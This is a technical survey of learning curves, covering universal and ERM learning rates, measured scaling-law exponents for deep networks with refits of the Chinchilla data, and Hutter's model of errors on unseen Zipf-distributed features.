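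A class's learning rate depends on how long an opponent can keep playing a game. The opponent names an input, hears its label and names another, and every possible answer must be consistent with some rule in the class, given the earlier answers. For thresholds on a line, the game can go on forever, because the opponent can ask about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining interval. For thresholds at whole numbers, a single answer of 1 leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the opponent cannot continue forever after every answer. A tree of questions that continues forever whatever the answers is called an infinite Littlestone tree, and a class without one can be learned at an exponential rate. In a harder version of the game, the opponent names one input, then two at once, then three, and every combination of labels must remain possible each time. A class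 with an infinite Littlestone tree can be learned at a rate of 1/n if it has no infinite tree of this second kind, and otherwise learning can be arbitrarily slow.

The exponential learner uses a strategy for the question game that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples consistent with the class. For a given source, there is some batch size b at which the strategy produces a perfect rule with probability at least 99%. The learner splits half its data into batches of this size and takes a majority vote of the resulting rules. The vote can be wrong only if many batches fail, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of batches. Because b depends on the unknown source, the learner uses the other half of the data to choose it.

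The VC dimension does not determine these categories. Consider a class whose inputs fall into groups of 1, 2, 3 and more items, where each rule gives the label 1 to some items within a single group and 0 to everything else. The VC dimension is infinite because the groups grow without limit, so no worst-case guarantee is possible. But a single example with label 1 identifies the group, which leaves finitely many rules, so the class learns exponentially for every fixed source. Hanneke, Moran and Zhang (2023) proved in *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* that similar categories exist for more than two labels, even infinitely many, up to logarithmic factors in the 1/n case.

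### Learners that only fit the sample

These results are about the best possible learner. In practice, people usually train a model to make as few errors as possible on the sample, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If several rules tie, ERM does not specify which to choose, and the theory assumes the worst choice. For the realizable case, Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found exactly four possible rates for classes that ERM can learn: e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n and arbitrarily slow.

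ERM can be much slower than the best learner. Consider thresholds at whole numbers again, and suppose that every label is 0. ERM may put the threshold just above the largest number seen so far, in which case it errs whenever a larger number appears. After n examples, the probability that the next one is larger than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1), and for some sources it is of that order at infinitely many sample sizes. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes no mistakes on such a source.

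The rate (log n)/n occurs in a class where each rule gives the label 1 to exactly one whole number. Suppose all the labels are 0 and the examples are drawn uniformly from m numbers. Until all m numbers have appeared in the sample, ERM may choose a rule that labels a missing number 1, which gives an error of 1/m. Seeing all m numbers takes about m·ln m examples. With n examples, the worst m is therefore about n/ln n, and the error is about (ln n)/n.

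### Fixed sources with noise

Bousquet and colleagues covered only sources without noise. In 2026 Hanneke and Moran completed the theory for the agnostic case. The best rate is e^(−n) for finite classes with at least two rules. For every infinite class, it is e^(−o(n)), o(n^(−1/2)) or arbitrarily slow. The same question games separate these three categories as in the noise-free case.

The rate e^(−o(n)) is nearly exponential. For any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, there is a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times e^(−ψ(n)). *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which applies fixed-source rates to a seller's problem, gives e^(−√n) and e^(−n/log n) as examples of such rates. A true exponential rate is impossible because of rare inputs with noisy labels. If noise flips a tenth of the labels, every label from a region of probability p is flipped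 with probability about 0.1^(pn). The learner then has to treat the flipped labels as correct, because they would be correct for some other source. An infinite class allows regions with ever smaller p, so no fixed exponential rate can hold.

The rate o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess error, multiplied by √n, tends to zero for every source, but no particular faster rate holds for all sources. The argument behind Tsybakov's exponents explains the improvement over n^(−1/2). When the best possible rule belongs to the class, any rule with a small excess error must be close to some best rule. The share D of inputs on which the two disagree therefore shrinks, and the noise √(D/n) falls faster than n^(−1/2). Without Tsybakov's condition, D may shrink arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Moran show that this happens by constructing a source with an infinite sequence of ever rarer inputs, whose labels they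 can make as close to coin flips as they need. For each of these inputs, there is a sample size at which any learner still has more than a 1 in 30 chance of getting the label wrong.

Hanneke and Xu (2025) found in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that empirical risk minimization (ERM) has only three possible rates: e^(−n) for finite classes, o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow for classes of infinite VC dimension.

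| Class of rules | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many rules (at least three) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds at whole numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Exactly one whole number has label 1 | e^(−n) | (log n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds anywhere on a line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
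| Straight lines in a plane | 1/n | (log n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| All labellings of the whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

If the VC dimension v is finite, the excess classification error of ERM eventually falls faster than n^(−1/2) for every data distribution. Excess error that fell as n^(−0.3) at all sample sizes would therefore rule out ERM on any class of finite VC dimension. The same exponent over a limited range of sample sizes rules out very little, because the bound √(v/n) is not useful until n is much larger than v, and the VC dimension of a large network can exceed the number of examples.

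### All labellings of a countable set

In the earlier task of learning arbitrary yes-or-no labels for infinitely many possible words, the class contains every labelling, so its VC dimension is infinite and it requires arbitrarily slow rates. After n examples the learner has seen at most n different words, so the unseen words have at least as much total probability as all the words beyond the n most common. If the labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen words wrong on average. If the words beyond the k most common have a total probability of 1/(2 + log₁₀ k), the expected error is then at least 10% after a thousand examples, 6% after a million and 3.6% after a trillion. Word frequencies with a heavier tail would make the error fall even more slowly.

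Other word frequencies give different curves for the same class and the same learner. If there are K words, all equally common, the error falls as e^(−n/K). Novikov derives a power law when the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which a word's probability is proportional to a power of its rank. Because the class of all labellings guarantees no rate, any exponent in its learning curve must come from the data distribution.

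## Exponents measured in deep networks

To measure a data exponent, researchers train the same kind of network on samples of different sizes, test every network on the same held-out examples, and fit a curve to the losses. The result depends heavily on which network they use at each sample size and on whether they also estimate the floor, the loss that would remain however large the sample. For language alone, published exponents range from 0.07 to more than 0.5, and some of the disagreement comes from different analyses of the same training runs.

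### The Baidu measurements

Hestness and colleagues shuffled each training set and cut it into pieces, each about twice as large as the last, that spanned a factor of 100 to 1,000 in size. For each piece they searched over network sizes, and usually over batch sizes and learning rates too, and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. The study took about 50 years of GPU time. These are the slopes of the straight lines they fitted on logarithmic axes:

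| Task | Loss | Training data | Exponent, no floor fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | Share of wrong tokens | Up to 4.5 million sequences | 0.128 |
| Next word | Log loss | 0.1% to 40% of a billion words | 0.066 |
| Next character | Log loss | 0.01% to 4% of the same text | 0.094–0.095 |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | First guess wrong | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | 0.309 |
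| Objects in photographs | All of five guesses wrong | Same | 0.488 |
| Objects in photographs | Log loss | Same | 0.35 |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | Up to 11,940 hours | 0.299 |

Two quite different recurrent architectures gave the same exponent for word-level language models to within 1%. Changing the optimiser for the character-level models lowered the loss by about 5% but left the exponent almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures reduce the error without changing the exponent, which probably depends on the task and the data.

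The ImageNet lines start at about 25 images per class because networks trained on fewer images did no better than guessing. The power law therefore covers a 32-fold range of sample sizes, over which top-1 error falls by about two thirds.

### What a missing floor does to the slope

None of the fits in the table includes a floor. Hestness and colleagues thought that their curves had not yet reached the region where irreducible error matters, but a floor changes the slope long before a curve levels off. Write L for the total loss after n examples, so that L = E∞ + A·n^(−β). On logarithmic axes the slope of the curve is (n/L)·dL/dn, which equals −β·A·n^(−β)/L. Since A·n^(−β) is the excess L − E∞,

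apparent exponent = β·(L − E∞)/L.

If a power law is fitted to the total loss near a given sample size, without subtracting the floor, the fitted exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the avoidable share of the loss. If the loss is 2.4 nats and the floor is 1.8, a quarter of the loss is avoidable, so a true exponent of 0.4 gives a fitted exponent of 0.1. With 5.7 times as much data, the loss falls to 2.1 nats and the fitted exponent falls to 0.06.

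Leaving the floor out of a fit changes the exponent most for text, where the floor is a big part of the loss and its value is unknown. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports fits to six models of different sizes from the open Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting the floor cut the fitted exponent for model size nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the model-size exponent of 0.07 published by Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020 is also too low, because that fit had no floor either.

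Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper made such measurements famous, fitted a formula with no floor either. For a network with P parameters it reads

L = [(P₀/P)^(γ/β) + n₀/n]^β,

where P₀, n₀ and γ are constants. If the network is very large, the first term vanishes and the total loss is a pure power law, (n₀/n)^β, which falls to zero. For a network of fixed size the formula behaves quite differently. As n grows, the loss approaches (P₀/P)^γ and the remaining excess shrinks as 1/n. Barkeshli and colleagues explain that Kaplan and colleagues chose the formula for this property. It therefore has the finite-dimensional law for log loss built in, so a good fit to it is weak evidence about whether fixed-size networks obey that law.

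Omitting the floor from the fit can't fully explain why Hestness and colleagues found an exponent as low as 0.066 for words. If the true exponent were 0.4, the floor would have to make up 84% of the loss in the middle of the range, and the slope would drop from 0.16 at the smallest training set to 0.02 at the largest. They saw a nearly straight line, which suggests a true exponent closer to the apparent one. But their tuning may have removed some of the curvature. At 10% of the corpus, the word models' losses rose above the line, as they would near a floor. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched for better settings, which brought the losses back to the line or just above it.

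One experiment, with translation networks of fixed size, included a floor in the fit. The exponents were 0.36 for 17 million parameters and 0.30 for 48 million, compared with 0.128 when the fit used the best network at each sample size and no floor. The two fits differ in the choice of network as well as in the floor, so the floor may not account for the whole gap.

### Chinchilla and its refits

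In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a study known as Chinchilla, after the language model that came out of it. They fitted the losses of more than 400 training runs, each making a single pass over its text, with

L = E∞ + C·P^(−γ) + A·n^(−β).

The first term is the error floor, the second is the error added by a network that is too small, and the third is the error added by too little data. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced this two-variable formula in 2020, and it is now standard. Fitting it to runs of many sizes gives a data exponent without a separate experiment in the data-limited regime.

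Hoffmann and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the fit more precisely, with β = 0.2849 and a floor of 1.693 nats. The extra digits matter because n is large. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β to 0.28 makes the data term 13% larger.

DeepMind never released the raw losses, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed them from the published figures. Their refit on 240 runs gave a data exponent of 0.366, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. In a test that resampled the runs 4,000 times, the loss floor and the data exponent differed significantly from the published values, but the model-size exponent (0.348 instead of 0.339) did not.

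The two fits nevertheless predict almost the same losses over the measured range, because the refit's higher floor and steeper fall nearly cancel. Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the refit with the same code and data and obtained a floor of 1.817 and β = 0.367. For a very large network, these values and the original ones both give a loss of 2.27 after 10 billion tokens. After 100 billion, the refit gives 2.01 and the original fit gives 1.99. At 10 trillion, the refit gives 1.85 and the original gives 1.77, and most of the difference comes from the floor.

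The refit also shows that a slope measured without accounting for the floor can be a poor estimate of β. For a very large network, this apparent exponent would be 0.14 at a billion tokens, 0.07 at 10 billion and 0.04 at 100 billion, although β is 0.367 throughout.

DeepMind's stated uncertainty was also too small. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-estimates the ratio β/(β + γ), which determines how fast the network should grow with the computing budget, using 115 points read from one of the original figures. The estimate, about 0.50, agrees with DeepMind's conclusion that network size and data should grow together, but its confidence interval is about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width DeepMind reported. The narrow interval reappears if each resampled fit starts from the solution of the first fit instead of starting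 afresh.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same formula to DeepMind's data points for C4, another collection of web text, and found a data exponent of 0.353. The fit forced the exponents for data and network size to be equal, because Hoffmann and colleagues had found that network size and data should grow in proportion on this text too. The value of 0.353 therefore depends partly on an assumption about model size.

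### A separate curve for each network size

The two-variable formula assumes that the data exponent is the same for small and large networks. Barkeshli and colleagues instead fitted E∞ + A·n^(−β) separately at each network size in DeepMind's data, so that each size had its own floor, constant and exponent. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.085 after they removed two extreme outliers. The mean is close to the joint fit's 0.367, but the spread is wide.

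They also trained transformers of their own, the architecture of modern language models, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. These networks had only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. With a single pass over the data, the exponents at different widths ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, with a mean of 0.511. When they scaled the initial weights and learning rates with width in a different way and used a context of 50 tokens, the mean was 0.41 for two layers and 0.36 for four.

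The joint fit to the first set of runs has a floor of 2.8 nats per token, one nat above the refitted Chinchilla floor. The two fits use different text and tokens, but much of the gap probably comes from the first set's short context and small networks. If so, the floor mostly reflects the limit of what such a network can learn rather than the randomness of language, and the exponent describes how fast the error approaches that limit. The finite-dimensional law applies to this approach, but the measured exponent is about half what the law predicts.

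### The dispute over the formula

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the two-variable formula. Fitting a separate curve for each network size cut the squared error on DeepMind's data to about a sixth of the formula's, though this approach has many more adjustable constants. For a fairer comparison, they fitted 80% of the runs, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this for 20 random splits. A small neural network given model size and data size had almost half the error of the formula, and so did kernel regression. They add that the formula has no theoretical basis and conflicts with exact results in some simple models. They would use a regression network to predict losses and separate curves to estimate exponents.

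Formulas also fail on very long training runs. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained small models on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind recommended. The models kept improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts, and no version of the fit matched the 150-million-parameter model. This could mean that the exponent falls at large n, or that the model was close to the lowest error it could reach.

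Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, instead propose a more flexible formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, so the exponent for data can change between parts of the curve. It also has a floor, a ceiling, and extra terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate. Close to the best possible performance, it reduces to the two-variable formula, which they consider a special case that people apply too widely.

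The formula was tested by extrapolating from smaller runs to larger ones. On DeepMind's losses, its typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the two-variable formula and 0.44% for a simpler variant with only a floor and bent power laws. The full formula extrapolated best on eight of nine language tasks and 61% of image classification tasks. Some of its simplified variants were best on the remaining image tasks.

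Random splits, as Barkeshli and colleagues used them, mostly test interpolation, and a regression network that interpolates well may still be useless beyond the largest run. The evidence favours formulas for extrapolation, but not because they fit well. Caballero and colleagues prove that their formula can approximate any continuous positive curve if it has enough bends, so a close fit is not evidence about the mechanism. They also find that the formula can predict past a bend only if some of the fitted runs lie near that bend. A curve that is straight over the measured range may change slope just beyond it.

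Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, confine the loss between the floor and L₀, the loss of uniform guessing, which for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats:

L = E∞ + (L₀ − E∞)·h/(1 + h).

Here h is a sum of three power laws, which represent the effects of too small a network, too few training examples seen, and too few distinct examples for a network of that size. When h is small, the excess is proportional to h, as in the standard formula. When Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most data, their formula's typical error on DeepMind's losses was 0.8%, compared with 2.7% for the two-variable formula.

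Better predictions did not bring a better-determined exponent. In a single pass, the number of examples seen equals the number of distinct examples, so the formula has two power laws in n, and DeepMind's data barely separate them:

| Analysis of DeepMind's runs | Floor, in nats | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, two-variable formula | 1.69 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same formula | 1.82 | 0.366 |
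| Barkeshli and colleagues, one curve for each network size | One for each size | 0.3–0.6, mean 0.41 |
| Bryant and Liu, examples seen | 1.46 (0.42 to 1.88) | 1.30 (0.11 to 5.11) |
| Bryant and Liu, distinct examples | Same fit | 0.18 (0.08 to 5.10) |

The term with exponent 1.30 contributes almost nothing, so its exponent is not strong evidence against slow learning. In the middle of the grid, at about 16 billion tokens, the term with exponent 0.18 is about 45 times larger. Bryant and Liu call the floor the hardest constant to determine, because estimating it requires runs in which network, data and training time are all large. On another published set of 238 language runs, their best estimate of the floor was zero, which would make text perfectly predictable.

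### Whether the curves are power laws

Viering and Loog reviewed the early deep-learning measurements in 2021 and judged only that power laws were a good candidate. Hestness and colleagues had not compared their power-law fits with other formulas or measured how good the fits were. Kaplan and colleagues had seen the power law only when network size and training time grew along with the data.

A power law is harder to identify when its exponent is small. Over the 400-fold range of the word models, a power law with exponent 0.066 stays within about 1% of a straight line in log n. A group at Google reported that its image-recognition scores rose logarithmically with the size of the training set. Viering and Loog point out that this cannot continue, because such a score has a maximum, but over a limited range a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent are nearly indistinguishable.

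For smaller learners, the evidence is mixed. One study fitted learning curves of decision trees on 121 datasets. Of the 86 curves that some simple formula fitted well, an exponential with a floor was best for 64 and a power law with a floor for 13. However, the study scored only how well each formula fitted the observed points. Another study trained neural networks on four artificial problems and found exponential curves when the inputs were binary and power laws when they were real numbers. In the largest comparison, power laws often fitted well, but other formulas with four constants did as well or better.

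Barkeshli and colleagues supplied part of the missing comparison by fitting their curves with a + b·e^(−cn), which has as many constants as a power law with a floor. For their first two-layer runs on web text, the exponential's squared error was 53 times larger than the power law's. They report factors of 50 to 100 for all their datasets, but the errors they list for the other two web-text experiments give factors of only about 15 and 6. The result still clearly favours the power law. However, a plain exponential is a weak alternative, because it falls at a single rate while these losses keep falling slowly over several orders of magnitude. They did not test a stronger alternative, a power law with a bend, on the data curves. They also warn that the fitted constants change with the range of n included in the fit, even on DeepMind's data, and that their confidence intervals don't account for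 this.

### Below one half and below one

In *Scaling laws literature review* (2023), Villalobos surveyed dozens of papers and, like Hutter, found that measured exponents were usually smaller than 1/2. This has not held up well. The two-layer transformers have an exponent of 0.51, and the exponents for some of DeepMind's network sizes reach 0.6. Viering and Loog mention a study of error rates that fitted a floor and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7. Bryant and Liu trained networks on up to 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs from 100 classes, and found exponents of 0.58 and 1.22, respectively, for the number of distinct images. These are exponents of h, so the excess loss falls more slowly where h is large. For the photographs, the local exponent of the excess loss is 0.6 at about 6,300 images, still more than 1/2.

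For most of these results the relevant comparison is 1, because the networks were scored by log loss. For language models trained in a single pass over the data, exponents fitted with a floor mostly lie between 0.28 and 0.6. The clearest exception is Bryant and Liu's refit of the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, many of which repeated the same text. It gives 0.85 for distinct tokens, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.61, and 0.93 for tokens processed. The translation and speech exponents are for error rates and are below 1/2, but the speech exponent was fitted without a floor, so it may be too low.

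A fair test of the finite-dimensional law needs many tokens per parameter. Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models on up to 640 tokens per parameter. Bryant and Liu's fit to 35 of these runs gives a data exponent of 0.42, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.50. In the middle of the grid, at about 56 tokens per parameter, the d/(2n) law gives an excess of 0.009 nats, while the fitted data term is about half a nat, some fifty times larger. However, the law assumes that training finds the best parameters for the sample, and a single pass over the text may stop well short of them.

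## Hutter's model: errors on cases not yet seen

Most exponents fitted to deep networks are smaller than the 1/2 or 1 of a finite-dimensional model. Hutter conjectures that this is because real data has unbounded complexity. New examples keep introducing things that no earlier example covered, so a learner is never just refining a fixed set of estimates.

A theory could express this by letting the model grow with the sample, as engineers do. It could also use a nonparametric method such as nearest neighbours, which compares each new case with all the stored ones, or a model with infinitely many parameters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hutter chose the model with numbered parameters because he wanted the simplest one that could show the effect. A growing model would mix the effects of data and model size, and nonparametric methods are harder to analyse. He warns that he has no indication that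 his findings carry over to the alternatives.

### A learner that only remembers

The inputs in Hutter's model are items, such as words, from an infinite numbered list. He calls these items features. Each example is feature i with probability θᵢ, independently of the other examples, and a given feature always has the same label. The learner stores each feature it sees with its label, and recalls the label if the feature comes up again. If the feature is new, the learner returns "undefined", which counts as an error.

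The learner therefore errs on the next example only if that example is new. The next example is feature i with probability θᵢ, and all n earlier examples missed feature i with probability (1 − θᵢ)^n. Adding up over all features gives the learning curve:

E(n) = Σᵢ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n.

The curve starts at E(0) = 1, since nothing has been memorized yet. There is no irreducible error, so E(n) is also the excess error. The labels do not appear in the formula, so every labelling of the features has the same learning curve. The sum also gives the probability that the next animal a biologist catches belongs to a species not yet recorded. In 1981 the statistician Anne Chao worked on estimating that probability from a sample when the true frequencies are unknown. Hutter takes the frequencies as given and derives the curve from them.

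Hutter proves that the expected loss stays within constant factors of E(n) for a broad family of losses, so they all have the same exponent. For example, if there are K possible labels and the learner guesses at random on new features, the error is E(n) times 1 − 1/K. If it instead gives each label probability 1/K on a new feature, the log loss is E(n) times ln K. The exponent for a coin does depend on the loss, because the estimate improves gradually. Hutter's learner has either seen a feature's label or has no information about it, so more data reduce the number of its mistakes but not their size.

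Measurements do not clearly confirm or refute this prediction. Hestness and colleagues found different exponents for the three losses on ImageNet, whereas the model predicts equal ones. But their fits did not include an error floor, so the underlying exponents could still be equal.

### Which features cause the errors

Each feature contributes one term to the sum, which falls exponentially with sample size, and the terms for rarer features fall more slowly. After 1,000 examples, a feature with probability 0.01 contributes 0.0000004 to the error because the learner has almost certainly seen it. A feature with probability 0.0001 contributes 0.00009, since the learner has probably missed it but will seldom need it. A feature with probability 0.001 contributes 0.00037, more than either. After n examples, the contribution is largest for features with probability θ = 1/n, so the error depends mainly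 on how many features have probabilities around 1/n. As n grows, the error comes from ever rarer features.

If there are m equally likely features and no others, every term is the same and

E(n) = (1 − 1/m)^n ≈ e^(−n/m).

With ten features, the error is 35% after 10 examples and 0.5% after 50. The average error over the first N predictions falls more slowly. It equals (m/N)·[1 − (1 − 1/m)^N], which is still 20% after 50 predictions and later falls as m/N. Hutter finds the exponential curve of little interest for explaining deep learning, because the model is finite and he regards the exponential as an artefact of noise-free labels and an all-or-nothing loss.

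### Zipf-distributed features

Suppose now that the features follow a Zipf distribution with tail exponent α, so that θᵢ is close to α·i^(−(α+1)) and the features beyond rank k have a total probability of about k^(−α). A rough argument already gives the data exponent. After n examples the learner has probably seen the features with probabilities well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The border lies at the rank k where α·k^(−(α+1)) = 1/n, which is k = (αn)^(1/(1+α)). The error is about the total probability beyond the border, or

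k^(−α) = (αn)^(−α/(1+α)).

The exponent is smaller than α because the border moves down the list more slowly than n grows. With α = 1, a hundred times more data moves the border only ten times further down.

Hutter derives the constant by turning the sum into an integral. For rare features (1 − θᵢ)^n is almost exactly e^(−nθᵢ), and common features stop mattering early, so

E(n) ≈ ∫ αx^(−(α+1)) · exp(−nαx^(−(α+1))) dx,

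where x runs over the ranks. He proves that this replacement changes the result by at most about 1/(en), where e is 2.718, and this becomes negligible next to a curve that falls more slowly than 1/n. The next step is to change the variable to v = nαx^(−(α+1)), the expected number of times that the feature at rank x has appeared. Then x = (nα/v)^(1/(1+α)), and collecting the powers of n gives

E(n) ≈ c·n^(−β), with β = α/(1+α) and c = α^(1/(1+α))/(1+α) · Γ(α/(1+α)).

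Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it equals the remaining integral of v^(−1/(1+α))·e^(−v). The constant stays between 0.886 and 1.214 for every α up to 1, so α affects the error almost entirely through the exponent.

| Tail exponent α | Data exponent β | Constant c | Error at n = 100 | Error at n = 10,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
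| 0.1 | 1/11 | 1.177 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2,048 times |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.125 | 0.24 | 0.052 | 8 times |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.886 | 0.089 | 0.0089 | 4 times |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.0012 | 2.8 times |

The learner needs about 80 examples to reduce its error to 10% when α = 1, and about 600 billion when α = 0.1.

These constants assume that θᵢ approaches α·i^(−(α+1)) exactly, as in Hutter's simulations, where the most common feature has probability 0.5 for α = 1. Novikov derives the same sum from a general model of how people and machines gain experience, and gives the constant for any normalisation. If the probabilities are exactly proportional to 1/i², the constant at α = 1 drops from 0.886 to 0.69, but the exponent stays at 1/2.

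*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which adapts Hutter's model to repeated attempts at the same task, mistakenly gives the exponent as 1/(1+α) instead of α/(1+α). The two expressions agree at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 the incorrect one gives 0.91 instead of 0.09. It also implies that heavier tails make learning faster. For small α the correct exponent is close to α, and *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) uses this approximation in a toy model of pretraining.

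Solving for α gives α = β/(1−β). The exponent of 0.37 from the refits of DeepMind's language runs would require α ≈ 0.58, and Baidu's 0.066 for words would require α ≈ 0.07. With Zipf data, the model can produce any exponent between 0 and 1, so it can match almost every measurement. A match is therefore weak support unless someone has measured α separately.

### Features that are rarer still

If each feature is half as likely as the one before, the probabilities fall faster than any power of the rank. The error is then about 1.44/n, or 0.014 after 100 examples and 0.00014 after 10,000. The features beyond the border have a total probability of around 1/n, about the same as the border feature itself. Hutter proves that any exponential distribution of features gives an error between two constant multiples of 1/n, which means an exponent of 1. Most measured exponents are much smaller, and he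 takes this as a hint that real data are not distributed like this, if the model reflects reality at all.

When the probabilities fall faster still, the error falls in steps. If θᵢ is proportional to 10^(−i²), the first three features have probabilities of about 0.999, 0.001 and 0.00000001. After 1,000 examples the error is 0.00037, or about 0.37/n. By 20,000 examples the learner has almost certainly seen the second feature, and the error has fallen to 0.00000001, about 5,000 times smaller than 1/n. It stays there until n approaches 100 million, when the third feature is likely to appear and the error is again about 0.37/n.

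Hutter shows that, similarly, whenever infinitely many features have positive probability, the error is at least a constant times 1/n at infinitely many sample sizes. In this weak sense power laws are universal in the model, but mostly with an exponent of 1, which doesn't help explain the learning curves of deep networks. An exponent below 1 needs a heavy tail of rare features. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sums up such theories as "heavy tail in, power scaling law out". With tails heavier than those of any Zipf distribution, the error falls more slowly than any power law, which is possible because the class of all labellings has no guaranteed rate.

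### What a single run can show

E(n) is an average over infinitely many samples, but experimenters can often do only a few runs, or one. The next-example errors of a single run are too noisy to show a curve. For Zipf data with α = 1, estimating the error after 10,000 examples to within 10% takes about 11,000 separate runs. After a million examples it takes about 113,000, because the errors are rarer.

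A single run estimates the running average much more precisely. Each feature causes exactly one error, when it first appears, so N times the running average is the number of different features among the first N examples. For α = 1 and N = 10,000 the expected number is 177, and by Hutter's variance formula the standard deviation is about 9. One run therefore gives the average error, 0.0177, to within about 5%. For Zipf data this relative uncertainty shrinks as N^(−1/(2+2α)), and Hutter proves that it tends to zero for every distribution of features.

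The averaged curve from one run can still mislead, because neighbouring points share nearly all of their errors. This makes the curve look much smoother than independent measurements with the same uncertainty would. A run that starts with an unlucky surplus of new features stays above the expected curve for a long time. Hutter compares the accumulated errors to a random walk with a weakening drift.

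Hutter checked the formulas on 1,000 artificial data sets of 50 examples each, drawn from ten equally likely features or from a Zipf distribution with α = 1. He also fitted power laws to the exact expected curves for α = 1 and α = 0.1. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091, except at very small n. The integral approximation becomes good once there are enough examples for the most common feature to appear about twice, which takes roughly 4 examples for α = 1 and 30 for α = 0.1. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they could not test whether the model describes neural networks, because the data came from the model itself.

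### How a few exponentials imitate a power law

A finite list of features gives a finite sum of exponentials, and the slowest-decaying one eventually dominates. Before that, the sum can closely resemble a power law. Suppose there are two features with probability 1/4 each, four with 1/16, eight with 1/64 and so on up to 256 features with 1/65,536 each (the small remainder goes to the two most common). That makes 510 features with only eight different probabilities. The expected error is then as follows.

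| Sample size n | Expected error | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | – |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.0090 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.00087 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000000009 | 6.0 |

Someone who measured this curve between 10 and 1,000 examples would report an exponent of about 1/2 and have no warning of the collapse that follows. A power law has no characteristic scale, but each exponential does, so a single exponential matches the power law only over a limited range. A sum of exponentials whose decay rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis matches it over a long range. Bochud and Challet (2008), in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, worked this out for averages of financial data. Each additional exponential extends the range by a constant factor, and for one exponent they tried, five exponentials were enough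 to cover a thousandfold range.

Psychologists have found the same effect in human learning. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports a reanalysis of 24 experiments on skill learning with 475 subjects. An exponential fitted more than 80% of the individual learning curves better than a power law did, but averaging over the subjects shifted the result towards the power law. People who learn at different exponential rates can produce a power law on average, just as features with different probabilities can. Novikov takes this as a reason not to infer anything about how a learner works internally from the shape of its curve.

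The imitation also limits what a measured exponent can show about Hutter's conjecture. The model with 510 features is finite-dimensional, with one label to learn per feature, yet its error curve has an exponent near 1/2 over a hundredfold range of sample sizes. A slow power law shows that the learner has not yet learned all the complexity in the data at the sample sizes measured. No finite experiment can show whether that complexity is unbounded, because the answer depends on all n. This may matter little in practice, because a finite supply of rare cases has the same effect as an infinite one if no available data set exhausts it.

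### The words of a novel

Hutter's only test with real data shows the same break. He took the first 20,469 words of Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, which is the file "book1" in the Calgary Corpus, a collection researchers use to compare data compression programs. He used each word's share of the total as its probability θᵢ and computed the learning curve for classifying words. The curve is the same for any such task, such as picking out the verbs or the words with a double letter.

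A power law fitted the curve reasonably well up to about 1,000 examples, but beyond that the error fell faster than the fit. More than half of the different words occur only once in the extract, so each of these has a probability of 1/20,469. The chance that the learner has not yet drawn a given one of them is 37% after 20,469 draws and 0.8% after 100,000. From there on the error falls exponentially. A longer extract would have included rarer words and moved the break from the power law further out, so this experiment can't show where the learning curve for English words would bend.

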